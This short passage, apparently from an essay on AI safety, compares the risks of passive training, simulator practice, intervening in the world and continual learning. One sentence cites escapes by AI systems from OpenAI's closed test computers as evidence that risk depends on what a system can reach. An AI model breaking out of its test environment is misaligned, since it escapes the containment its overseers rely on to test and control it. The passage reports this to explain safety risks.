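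Passive training also protects less well when the system will later act. A model trained only on records makes its first untested moves after release, when the consequences are real, and it may fail as the passive Atari networks did. A hospital that installed such a system would be letting it explore on patients. For these systems, practice in a simulator before release is safer than no practice.

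The danger also depends on how a system chooses its experience. Asking a question rarely harms anyone, and writing a proof that a checker rejects harms no one. Intervening is riskier, and the risk depends on what the system can reach, as the escapes from OpenAI's closed test computers showed. Learning from a continuing stream is the hardest to make safe because developers can never finish testing. A model that passed every test on Monday may have different, untested weights by Friday.
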